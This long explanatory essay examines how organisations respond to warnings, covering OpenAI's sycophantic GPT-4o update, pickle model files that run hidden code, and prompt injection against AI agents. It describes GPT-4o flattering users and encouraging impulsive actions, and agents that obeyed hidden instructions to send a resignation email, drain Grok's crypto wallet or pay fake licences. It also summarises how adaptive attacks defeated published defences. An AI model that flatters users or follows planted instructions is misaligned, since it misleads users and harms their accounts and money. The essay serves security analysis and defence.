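In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that whether people act after a near miss depends on how they interpret it. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. In their discussion on PreventionWeb, the researchers call this a "resilient" near miss. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people see the same kind of event as a disaster that almost happened and are more likely to take precautions. After a storm, for example, a family may remember that its house survived or that a falling tree only just missed the bedroom.

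Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that was already known to have caused accidents. They could easily overlook other near misses. For instance, pilots had landed successfully at Burbank after steep, fast approaches before a Southwest Airlines flight that made one ran off the short runway in 2000.

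Browser makers who acted early on SHA-1 had the earlier failure of MD5 as a precedent, but a flaw in a new type of AI product often has no comparable precedent.

Counting near misses does not show how dangerous they are. In one month at four American airports, monitoring equipment recorded 40 occasions when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but no taxiway collisions between aircraft. The rate per 100,000 encounters was about 30 at Memphis and 5 at New York's John F. Kennedy airport. Either Memphis was more dangerous, or people there were better at handling aircraft close together.

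Leaders also influence whether staff report near misses. Madsen and colleagues studied problems recorded during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News reports that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia flew during a period when staff reported few near misses. The comparison is observational, so other changes at NASA may have contributed. Still, it suggests that a company with few recorded near misses may be overlooking them.

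### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's own testers warned the company before it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

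Part of the problem was how OpenAI scored answers in reinforcement learning. It combined several scores, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer information. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

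A hypothetical example shows how harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose that an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main score has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Honest answer: 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds one third. If one change sets w at 20%, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises w to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

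OpenAI reviewed the combined update in several ways before launch:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers | Extended use of the model | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No specific test for sycophancy |
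| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers did not explicitly identify it in this update, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

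The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had used user approval both to train the model, in part, and to test it, in part, so a model that had learned to flatter users would score well in both. The testers' judgment was vague, but it was the only evidence in the review that pointed to the problem.

OpenAI's decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. "Slightly off" is hardly a reasoned claim that a model will harm people, and testers may say similar things about updates that turn out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It does not say in its account how often testers had objected before, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously it should have taken this objection. But a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have done little harm.

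The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fix was much faster than the repair of Heartbleed because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls.

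OpenAI's explanation changed as it investigated. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first official account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May also described the testers' doubts and the missing tests.

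OpenAI then promised to formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and user trials looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its review process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. But it did not say who could block a launch or how strong a tester's objection had to be.

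Later events reveal little about whether OpenAI kept to these rules. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI once kept GPT-4o after fans opposed its removal, but then decided to retire it on 13 February 2026. Many of these fans disliked the colder personality of the newer GPT-5.2. OpenAI was therefore willing to disappoint some users, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Neither decision tests the rule, which concerns new models that users like but testers have doubts about. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know which launches OpenAI had delayed because of testers' doubts, and what happened when it overruled the testers.

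### Unheard, outweighed or without authority

Sometimes nobody recognises an event as a warning. NASA treated the Atlantis flight as a success, so the foam strike prompted little investigation. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process did not yet include their work. An organisation can reduce this problem by testing for known risks and asking staff to report near misses.

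Decision-makers may also hear a warning but give more weight to something else. OpenAI knew that some testers were uneasy but trusted the user data more. Collecting more reports would not have solved this. A rule agreed before the tests about which objections would stop a launch would have been more useful, because it would have made doubts harder to dismiss after favourable results.

In other cases, the people who take a warning seriously have no authority to act on it. Some operators who answered the Heartbleed survey knew about the flaw but did not control the machines that still had it. Thiokol's engineers wanted to delay the Challenger launch, but only managers could decide. Such people need the power to stop the work or a direct route to someone who has it. The warnings that OpenAI employees gave in 2026 raise the same issue.

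These failures can occur together. Before the Challenger launch, managers heard the engineers' warning but found it unconvincing, and the engineers could not stop the launch. The GPT-4o case may have been similar. OpenAI did not say in its account who made the decision or whether any tester asked for a delay. If one did, better evidence might not have been enough unless testers also had a say in the launch decision.

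## AI model files that can run hidden code

In 2003 the developers of Python, the language most people use to build AI models, warned users not to open pickle files from sources they did not trust. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. The warning was precise and easy to check, but AI developers still made pickle the usual format for sharing models. PyTorch, the main library for opening these files, did not restrict them by default until 2025.

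### How opening a file runs code

Most data formats describe the data. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding it, and a part of Python called the pickle machine follows them one at a time. It keeps unfinished results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. To rebuild an array of model weights, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It looks up a function whose name is in the file, such as one that creates an array.
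2. It puts the function's inputs, such as the array's size, on the stack.
3. It calls the function with those inputs and puts the result on the stack.
4. It fills in or alters the result.
5. At a stop instruction, it returns whatever is on top of the stack as the finished object.

An ordinary pickle loader is dangerous because it accepts the name of almost any function on the computer, including functions that delete files or start other programs. An attacker can add a call to one of these functions and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The call runs with the user's permissions while the file is loading. The model then works normally, so the user may notice nothing.

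*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes pickle's popularity to the same flexibility. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including types a researcher has just invented, and PyTorch's standard save function uses it.

Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest website for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors in September 2022. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), the first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which lists in plain text each array's name, the type of number it holds and similar details. The rest of the file contains the numbers. If the header describes an array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, the loader reads 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes into memory. The loader never looks up a function, so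 an attacker has no function to replace.

The simpler safetensors format cannot store a model's architecture (how its parts connect) or the state of an unfinished training run. Whoever opens the file has to get the architecture from somewhere else, such as a library that includes it.

### From the warning to a safer default

In 2001 a user complained in a Python bug report, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, that the manual made pickle sound safe for data from strangers. His example was cookies, which a website stores in a visitor's browser and later reads back. If a site pickled its cookies, a visitor could send back a hostile one and take over the server. In *3.14.6 Security*, a page of the Python 2.2 manual, the developers advised against opening pickled data of doubtful origin. They admitted that one of Python's own cookie tools did this by default, and called it a "huge security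 hole".

At the time, Python's pickle loader offered some protection by checking whether a programmer had marked certain functions as safe before calling them. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) announced that Python would drop these checks because nobody had audited them and known bugs made them easy to get around. Van Rossum and Peters thought it better for people to know that a format was insecure than to trust a defence nobody had tested. Python replaced the checks with a one-sentence warning not to unpickle data from an untrusted source. The warning was adequate for a program that read only its own files, but AI developers later used pickle to exchange files with strangers.

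Security researchers demonstrated the danger several times. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) presented attacks on pickle in general at the Black Hat security conference. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), the first people to point out the risk for AI models worked on Fickling, a tool the company Trail of Bits released for inspecting and altering pickled models. In 2022, a speaker at the DEF CON conference argued in the title of a talk that a decade had only made things worse.

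Two remedies arrived that autumn, safetensors and a restricted loader in PyTorch 1.13. The loader, which users had to turn on themselves, opens pickle files but permits only a short list of functions, mostly those needed to rebuild arrays.

Malicious files were already circulating. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) opened 12,973 model files from Hugging Face in an isolated environment, recorded what each one did, and found 14 that were malicious. Nine of these, about one in every 1,400 files tested, contained the same code for giving a remote attacker control of the computer. The other five look more like experiments, since three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". Kellas and colleagues cite another study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year,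 and report that almost all malicious models on the site use pickle.

In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the restricted loader would become the default. The announcement mentioned a recent attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which an intern had hidden code in saved models to disrupt the company's training runs. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, so the attack may only have strengthened the case for a decision already made. PyTorch (2025) called the new default an important security improvement when it released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025.

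By the definition used for RC4, PyTorch had now retired the practice of following whatever instructions a model file contained, but not the pickle format itself. Version 2.6 still opens pickle files that use only permitted functions, and a user can restore the old behaviour by changing one setting.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

On 18 April 2025 a vulnerability database published a report of a flaw in the restricted loader itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an attacker could use the flaw to run code on computers with PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier, even if the user had turned the restrictions on. The finder noted in a report, included in OSV's *PyTorch* entry, that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe. People who had followed the advice to use it were therefore exposed without knowing it. Van Rossum and Peters had wanted to avoid this false sense of security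 in 2003.

Anyone who installed version 2.6 in the eleven weeks before the flaw became public received both the stricter default and the fix.

A second flaw followed on 27 January 2026 (Ubuntu, *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026). A malicious file could corrupt memory while the restricted loader was reading it, and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10 (NVD, *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*), but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists two Debian releases as still vulnerable. One of them supplies PyTorch 1.13.1, which also predates the change of default. In March 2026, the user ez-lbz reported in *Submit #774681* (2026) that a newer PyTorch loading function could still fall back to unrestricted pickle.

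The restricted loader is still useful despite these flaws. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and it stopped all of them. An attacker now has to exploit a flaw in the loader, which PyTorch can fix in the next version. With an unrestricted pickle loader, an attacker only has to persuade someone to open a file.

### How much pickle remains

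In a 2024 study, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories (the folders in which people publish models) on Hugging Face. They identified the format of each model file from its contents. Of 22,834 files, 13,466 (59%) were in formats the researchers class as unsafe, and the other 9,368 were in safetensors.

Their unsafe class is broad. Only 8,609 of its files, or 38%, were in pickle or PyTorch's formats built on it. The class also includes 2,357 files from NumPy, a library for working with arrays, and 1,919 in ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. A NumPy file can contain pickled objects, but many contain only numbers. The researchers' ONNX attack hid code in the file's descriptive notes, and the victim would have had to run that code separately.

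The researchers also added harmless code to copies of 10,528 files in the unsafe class, and the code ran in 96% of cases. This shows that someone who could replace such a file could usually make it run their own code. It does not mean that 96% of the published files were dangerous to open.

Kellas and colleagues measured the site at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and judging formats by file extension. At the last point, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files, and 21% of models were available only as pickle. According to *PickleFuzzer*, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years.

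That rise overstates how much people still depended on pickle. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and people who downloaded those repositories may not have opened the pickle file. The site was also growing fast, and the number of repositories above the threshold rose sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661. But repositories with no alternative to pickle accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month and made up 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

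Newer repositories use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%).

| Period | Sample | Pickle found in |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | 38% of files |
| March 2025 | 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 44.9% of repositories |
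| July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 new repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% of repositories |

The last study left out every older repository, so its 9.3% figure for pickle's share can't be compared directly with the 44.9% found a year earlier. The lower figure probably means that most people publishing a new model now choose another format, while the old files stay where they are. Some new work still uses pickle. The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, and the most popular of these, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

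### Why people kept pickle

Publishers rarely deleted old files. Casey, Damian and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. Of those that added a safetensors version, 98.7% kept the original. Older programs may need the original, but keeping it leaves the unsafe file available to everyone.

Some models also need functions that the restricted loader does not permit. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would block. In response, the text-analysis library flair switched the restrictions off in its own code. Its users get unrestricted loading even with the latest version of PyTorch and may never see the setting.

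Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to deal with this problem. It analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions that library's genuine models need, and permits only those. In a test with 252 harmless models, PickleBall wrongly blocked 51, while PyTorch's restricted loader blocked 95. PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models. But a developer who switched to it would have lost access to a fifth of the harmless models, which helps explain why library makers preferred to turn protection off.

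Pickle files also reappear after a model's original developer has stopped using them. Companies now release many large language models in safetensors, but people who adapt these models and publish the results sometimes add a pickle file that records the training settings.

### What moved people away from it

Hugging Face did much of the conversion work itself, using an automatic tool that makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and asks the owner to add the copy to the repository. In the study of 1,032 older repositories, 95.7% of the changes that added safetensors files came from accepting such a request. A contributor to the project added the first safetensors files six days after the format's release.

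Across the whole site, though, owners left 83.5% of 43,596 conversion requests open and accepted only 13.9%. Hugging Face staff accepted 93% of theirs. The acceptance rate for all owners rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many open requests may have gone to owners who no longer maintained their repositories, rather than owners who objected. Casey, Damian and colleagues suspected a lack of trust, but in the 27 requests they found with real discussion, owners mostly wanted to check that the new file worked. Some converted models did crash or give worse results. In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, which had to open pickle files to convert them.

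Some people who cared little about security adopted safetensors for its speed. One developer wrote that the format's main attraction was that files loaded much faster. Users got this benefit immediately, even if they never encountered a malicious file.

Hugging Face also scans uploads and labels suspicious pickle files, but its labels have been unreliable. In the 2024 study, the scanner flagged 60% of the files in pickle and PyTorch's related formats. Qin and colleagues later found the opposite problem. When they ran PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, it wrongly flagged 25.1% of them. All 21 files that the site had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of new repositories were among these harmless files. Users who see many false alarms may learn to ignore real ones.

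Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that traces what a file's instructions would do without running them. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues also designed the test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### Comparison with ordinary software

Pickle followed the usual stages from warning to remaining use, but no researcher had to prove the danger first. Its designers had built it to call functions, so pickle files could run code, and this was documented in the manual. Developers only had to decide whether they trusted the people who sent them files. With SHA-1, by contrast, companies could reasonably say for years that a collision was too expensive to produce. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes pickle's danger as an acceptable risk while the field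 was young, but unacceptable once sharing models became central to it.

PyTorch first offered restricted loading in November 2022 and made it the default 26 months later. Those 26 months are a fairer measure of AI developers' delay than the 22 years from 2003 to 2025, since PyTorch did not exist for more than half of that time. The change was fairly quick compared with the move away from MD5 certificates, though PyTorch did not need the agreement of hundreds of certificate authorities and websites.

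The work of converting and testing a model also falls on its publisher, while the risk falls on the person who downloads it. This is the externality described earlier, and it is consistent with the low acceptance of conversion requests even when a tool had already done most of the work. PyTorch's default put the decision on the downloader's side, as browsers did when they refused SHA-1 certificates. But the maker of a library such as flair can switch off PyTorch's restrictions for everyone who uses the library, while a website could not switch off the refusal in its visitors' browsers.

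Safetensors also doesn't protect users from code supplied separately from the weights. Many new models have unusual architectures, so their publishers include Python code to go with them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code on five sites. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights are in safetensors. A user who loads the model with "trust_remote_code" enabled also downloads and runs the publisher's Python files.

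This code is easier to inspect than a pickle file because it is ordinary text, and with this setting the user has to agree to run it. But in about 600 discussions among developers, Siddiq and colleagues found persistent confusion about what the setting does. An attacker who takes over a well-known publisher's account could also change the code after people have learned to trust it.

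## Prompt injection in deployed AI agents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or documents that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. AI developers could replace the pickle file format with one that holds only data, but they have no such replacement for the material agents read. Researchers have demonstrated the flaw on real products since 2023, yet companies keep giving agents more to read and more power to act on it.

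### Instructions and data in one text

A language model receives everything as one continuous text, called a prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The system puts the recruiter's instruction and the CV into the same prompt, so if the candidate has added a hidden line telling the model to approve the application, the model may follow it.

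The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Nothing in this process separates commands from the material it is meant to examine. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give more weight to the recruiter's part of the prompt. These measures make the model less likely to obey the candidate's line, but they can't rule it out, because the markers are also text.

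Programmers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name. If the visitor typed part of a command instead, the database carries it out. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately, so the database can treat whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

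The NCSC once compared prompt injection to SQL injection, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. In December 2025 David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection, which he thinks prompt injection may never have. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning that an attacker can trick it into using powers the attacker lacks.

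The history of SQL injection is a useful guide to how developers might respond to prompt injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. According to David C, better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

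### From chatbots to agents

The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the flaw under the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. Early demonstrations did little harm. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes one in which the Stanford student Kevin Liu typed a request that got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. As the user, Liu interfered only with his own conversation. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described attacks on real applications that work through material the AI system reads, so the attacker needs no access to the system itself.

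These indirect attacks become more dangerous when the system can act. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent may forward a private file or spend money. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the agent did. Brave, a competing browser maker that had already found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable.

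Many people have given agents access to their accounts anyway. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers and 20% to their financial accounts. Researchers have also continued to break agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had done so in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw. One target was Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

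Letting an agent read untrusted text while it has the power to do harm is a weak security practice. The danger has been warned about and demonstrated, but the practice has no complete replacement. A developer could end it immediately by removing the agent's tools or its access to outside text, but the agent would then be much less useful. The three years since the 2023 demonstrations are therefore weaker evidence of needless delay than the years websites spent using SHA-1 when better hash functions already existed.

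### Whether vendors have grown used to the risk

Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025) applied Vaughan's account of NASA to companies that sell AI products. These companies let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences, even though models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has written part of the input. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax their checks or drop human review. Rehberger wrote that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack did real economic harm and made headlines.

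Later that month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) made the case for selling such products anyway. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company trains the model to ignore hostile instructions, monitors for attacks, and has the agent ask for confirmation before buying something or sending an email. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks. OpenAI expects these measures to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive while users benefit from the agent.

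OpenAI clearly understands that an absence of attacks doesn't mean its agent is secure. It published an example in which a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. But NASA had also formally acknowledged the danger from the space shuttle's seals before the Challenger disaster, so openness about a risk doesn't show that a company is handling it well. A record of whether vendors remove checks or give agents more power as time passes without a disaster would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely have one.

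The comparison with scams is only partly reassuring, because an attack that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many others, while a scammer usually has to deceive people one at a time. However, the vendor can update every copy at once, which isn't possible with people.

Some layers of defence also act too late. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed a hidden instruction to Manus, an agent that could recognise such instructions and alert its owner. According to TechRadar, Manus alerted the owner only after it had run the researchers' code. Its developers have since fixed this weakness. Confirmation requests come before the action, but they depend on the user noticing that something is wrong, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them.

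### Defences tested only on known attacks

Whether layered protection makes the risk tolerable depends on how well each layer works. Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks that worked against earlier models, and report the percentage that succeed. A low percentage shows that the defence stops most of those attacks, but a real attacker can change a failed attack and try again.

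Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from trying again. If each new attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99% of prompt injection attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. These figures apply only if the attempts differ, because sending the same message 300 times might achieve nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

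Image recognition researchers had already found that fixed tests can be misleading. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a program misidentifies them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, were among those who broke published defences with variants of known attacks. The lesson was to test each defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

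According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most researchers who defend language models no longer test their defences against attacks adapted to them. The team, which included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. The developers of most of these had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team used programs that repeatedly revised an attack based on the target's responses, and held a competition with more than 500 people. They tested ten of the defences on prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

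| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate program that filters out attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
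| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Fixed attacks succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

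These percentages overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters their program had access to the filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. They tested whether the defences could be broken and did not try to measure the effort required. A criminal with a few attempts and no feedback would do worse. The team also accepted that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results are strong evidence against claims of near-immunity, but they don't measure a particular user's risk of being robbed.

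OpenAI's work on Atlas comes closer to an adaptive test. The company used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack its browser agent. This attacker tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and uses the copy's reasoning and actions to revise it, repeating this several times before its final attempt. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the attacks that worked. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, so OpenAI could fix some weaknesses before anyone else was known to have used them.

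OpenAI didn't publish the attacker's success rate before or after the December update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. A published rate would be informative only if OpenAI also reported how many attempts the attacker was allowed and what information it had about the defence. The agent could also improve against OpenAI's own attacker without improving as much against people, who outperformed the automated search in the 2025 study.

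Attacks can also be hard for filters to distinguish from ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use. Nasr and colleagues had also found that many successful attacks did not look harmful. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many ordinary messages.

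### Limits on what an agent can do

Some agent designs work like PyTorch's restricted loader. They use ordinary program code to limit what the agent can do when hostile text gets past the model's defences. David C recommends this approach and cites 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on it.

He also likes a simple rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model reads text from someone, it should keep only the powers that person has. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its files, so an agent shouldn't be able to open them while it is reading the stranger's email. A hypothetical email assistant could apply the rule like this:

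1. The user asks for a summary of the day's email.
2. Before the model sees any messages, the program switches off its tools for opening files, sending email and making payments.
3. The model reads the messages and writes the summary. A hidden instruction could make the summary wrong, but the model has no tool with which to send anything.
4. To reply to a message, the user starts a new session. The program leaves the old messages and the summary out of it, since either could carry the hidden instruction along.

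Users of such an assistant have to do more themselves. It could not read an invitation and add the meeting to a calendar by itself, although many people want an agent for that kind of task. Developers can limit some of these actions instead of removing them, for example with a spending cap or a list of approved recipients.

Unlike a filter, a spending cap limits how much a successful attack can take. Suppose an agent controls a wallet holding $150,000, and a successful attacker can empty it. With a filter that stops 99% of attacks, the expected loss per attack is $1,500. If the attacker adapts and succeeds 95% of the time, the expected loss rises to $142,500. A cap of $100 a day limits the loss to that amount each day, even without a filter and however clever the attacker is. But the owner then has to approve a legitimate payment of $5,000 separately.

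OpenAI has adopted narrower safeguards for agents that open links. A web address can carry information to whoever runs the site, so an attacker could try to make an agent open an address containing the user's private data. OpenAI says the safeguards are meant to prevent this kind of quiet leak, but do not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Although they cover only one route for leaking data, outsiders can test such a specific promise more easily than a general claim that an agent resists manipulation.

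### Thefts from AI-controlled wallets

Attackers have since taken money. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing messages to an AI program. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In March 2025 Grok's wallet began earning fees from a new token, and these exceeded $200,000 by 10 March, according to ForkLog. On 7 March a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether, a cryptocurrency. Bankless reports that Bankr quickly stopped responding to Grok to protect the remaining fees.

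Bankr later rewrote its agent without this block. On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted an encoded message, which Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's program treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) put their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar range. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding.

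This theft was preventable without a complete fix for prompt injection. Bankr had blocked the same route 14 months earlier, and its documentation already described lists of approved recipients. CryptoSlate also thought that spending limits or human confirmation could have changed the outcome. After the theft, Bankr restored a stronger version of the block. The case fits Rehberger's argument only loosely, because the developer's account does not suggest that anyone decided the block was unnecessary. The company may have forgotten it. If so, an automatic test that repeated the 2025 attack after every rewrite would probably have caught the omission.

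Fifteen days after the theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, but the total loss was unconfirmed. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, suspected prompt injection and identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. One victim thought the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way. If he was right, the breach was an ordinary theft of credentials and provides little evidence about AI agents.

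The confirmed losses from prompt injection at Bankr are tiny compared with the more than $168 million in cryptocurrency that thieves stole in the first quarter of 2026. This gives some support to vendors who call the risk tolerable, but the losses may be low partly because few agents control much money yet.

Attackers have started looking for more victims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered programmers a fake software library, with instructions for their agents to buy a licence. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent with browsing and payment tools. Four of the models paid, two from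 Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family.

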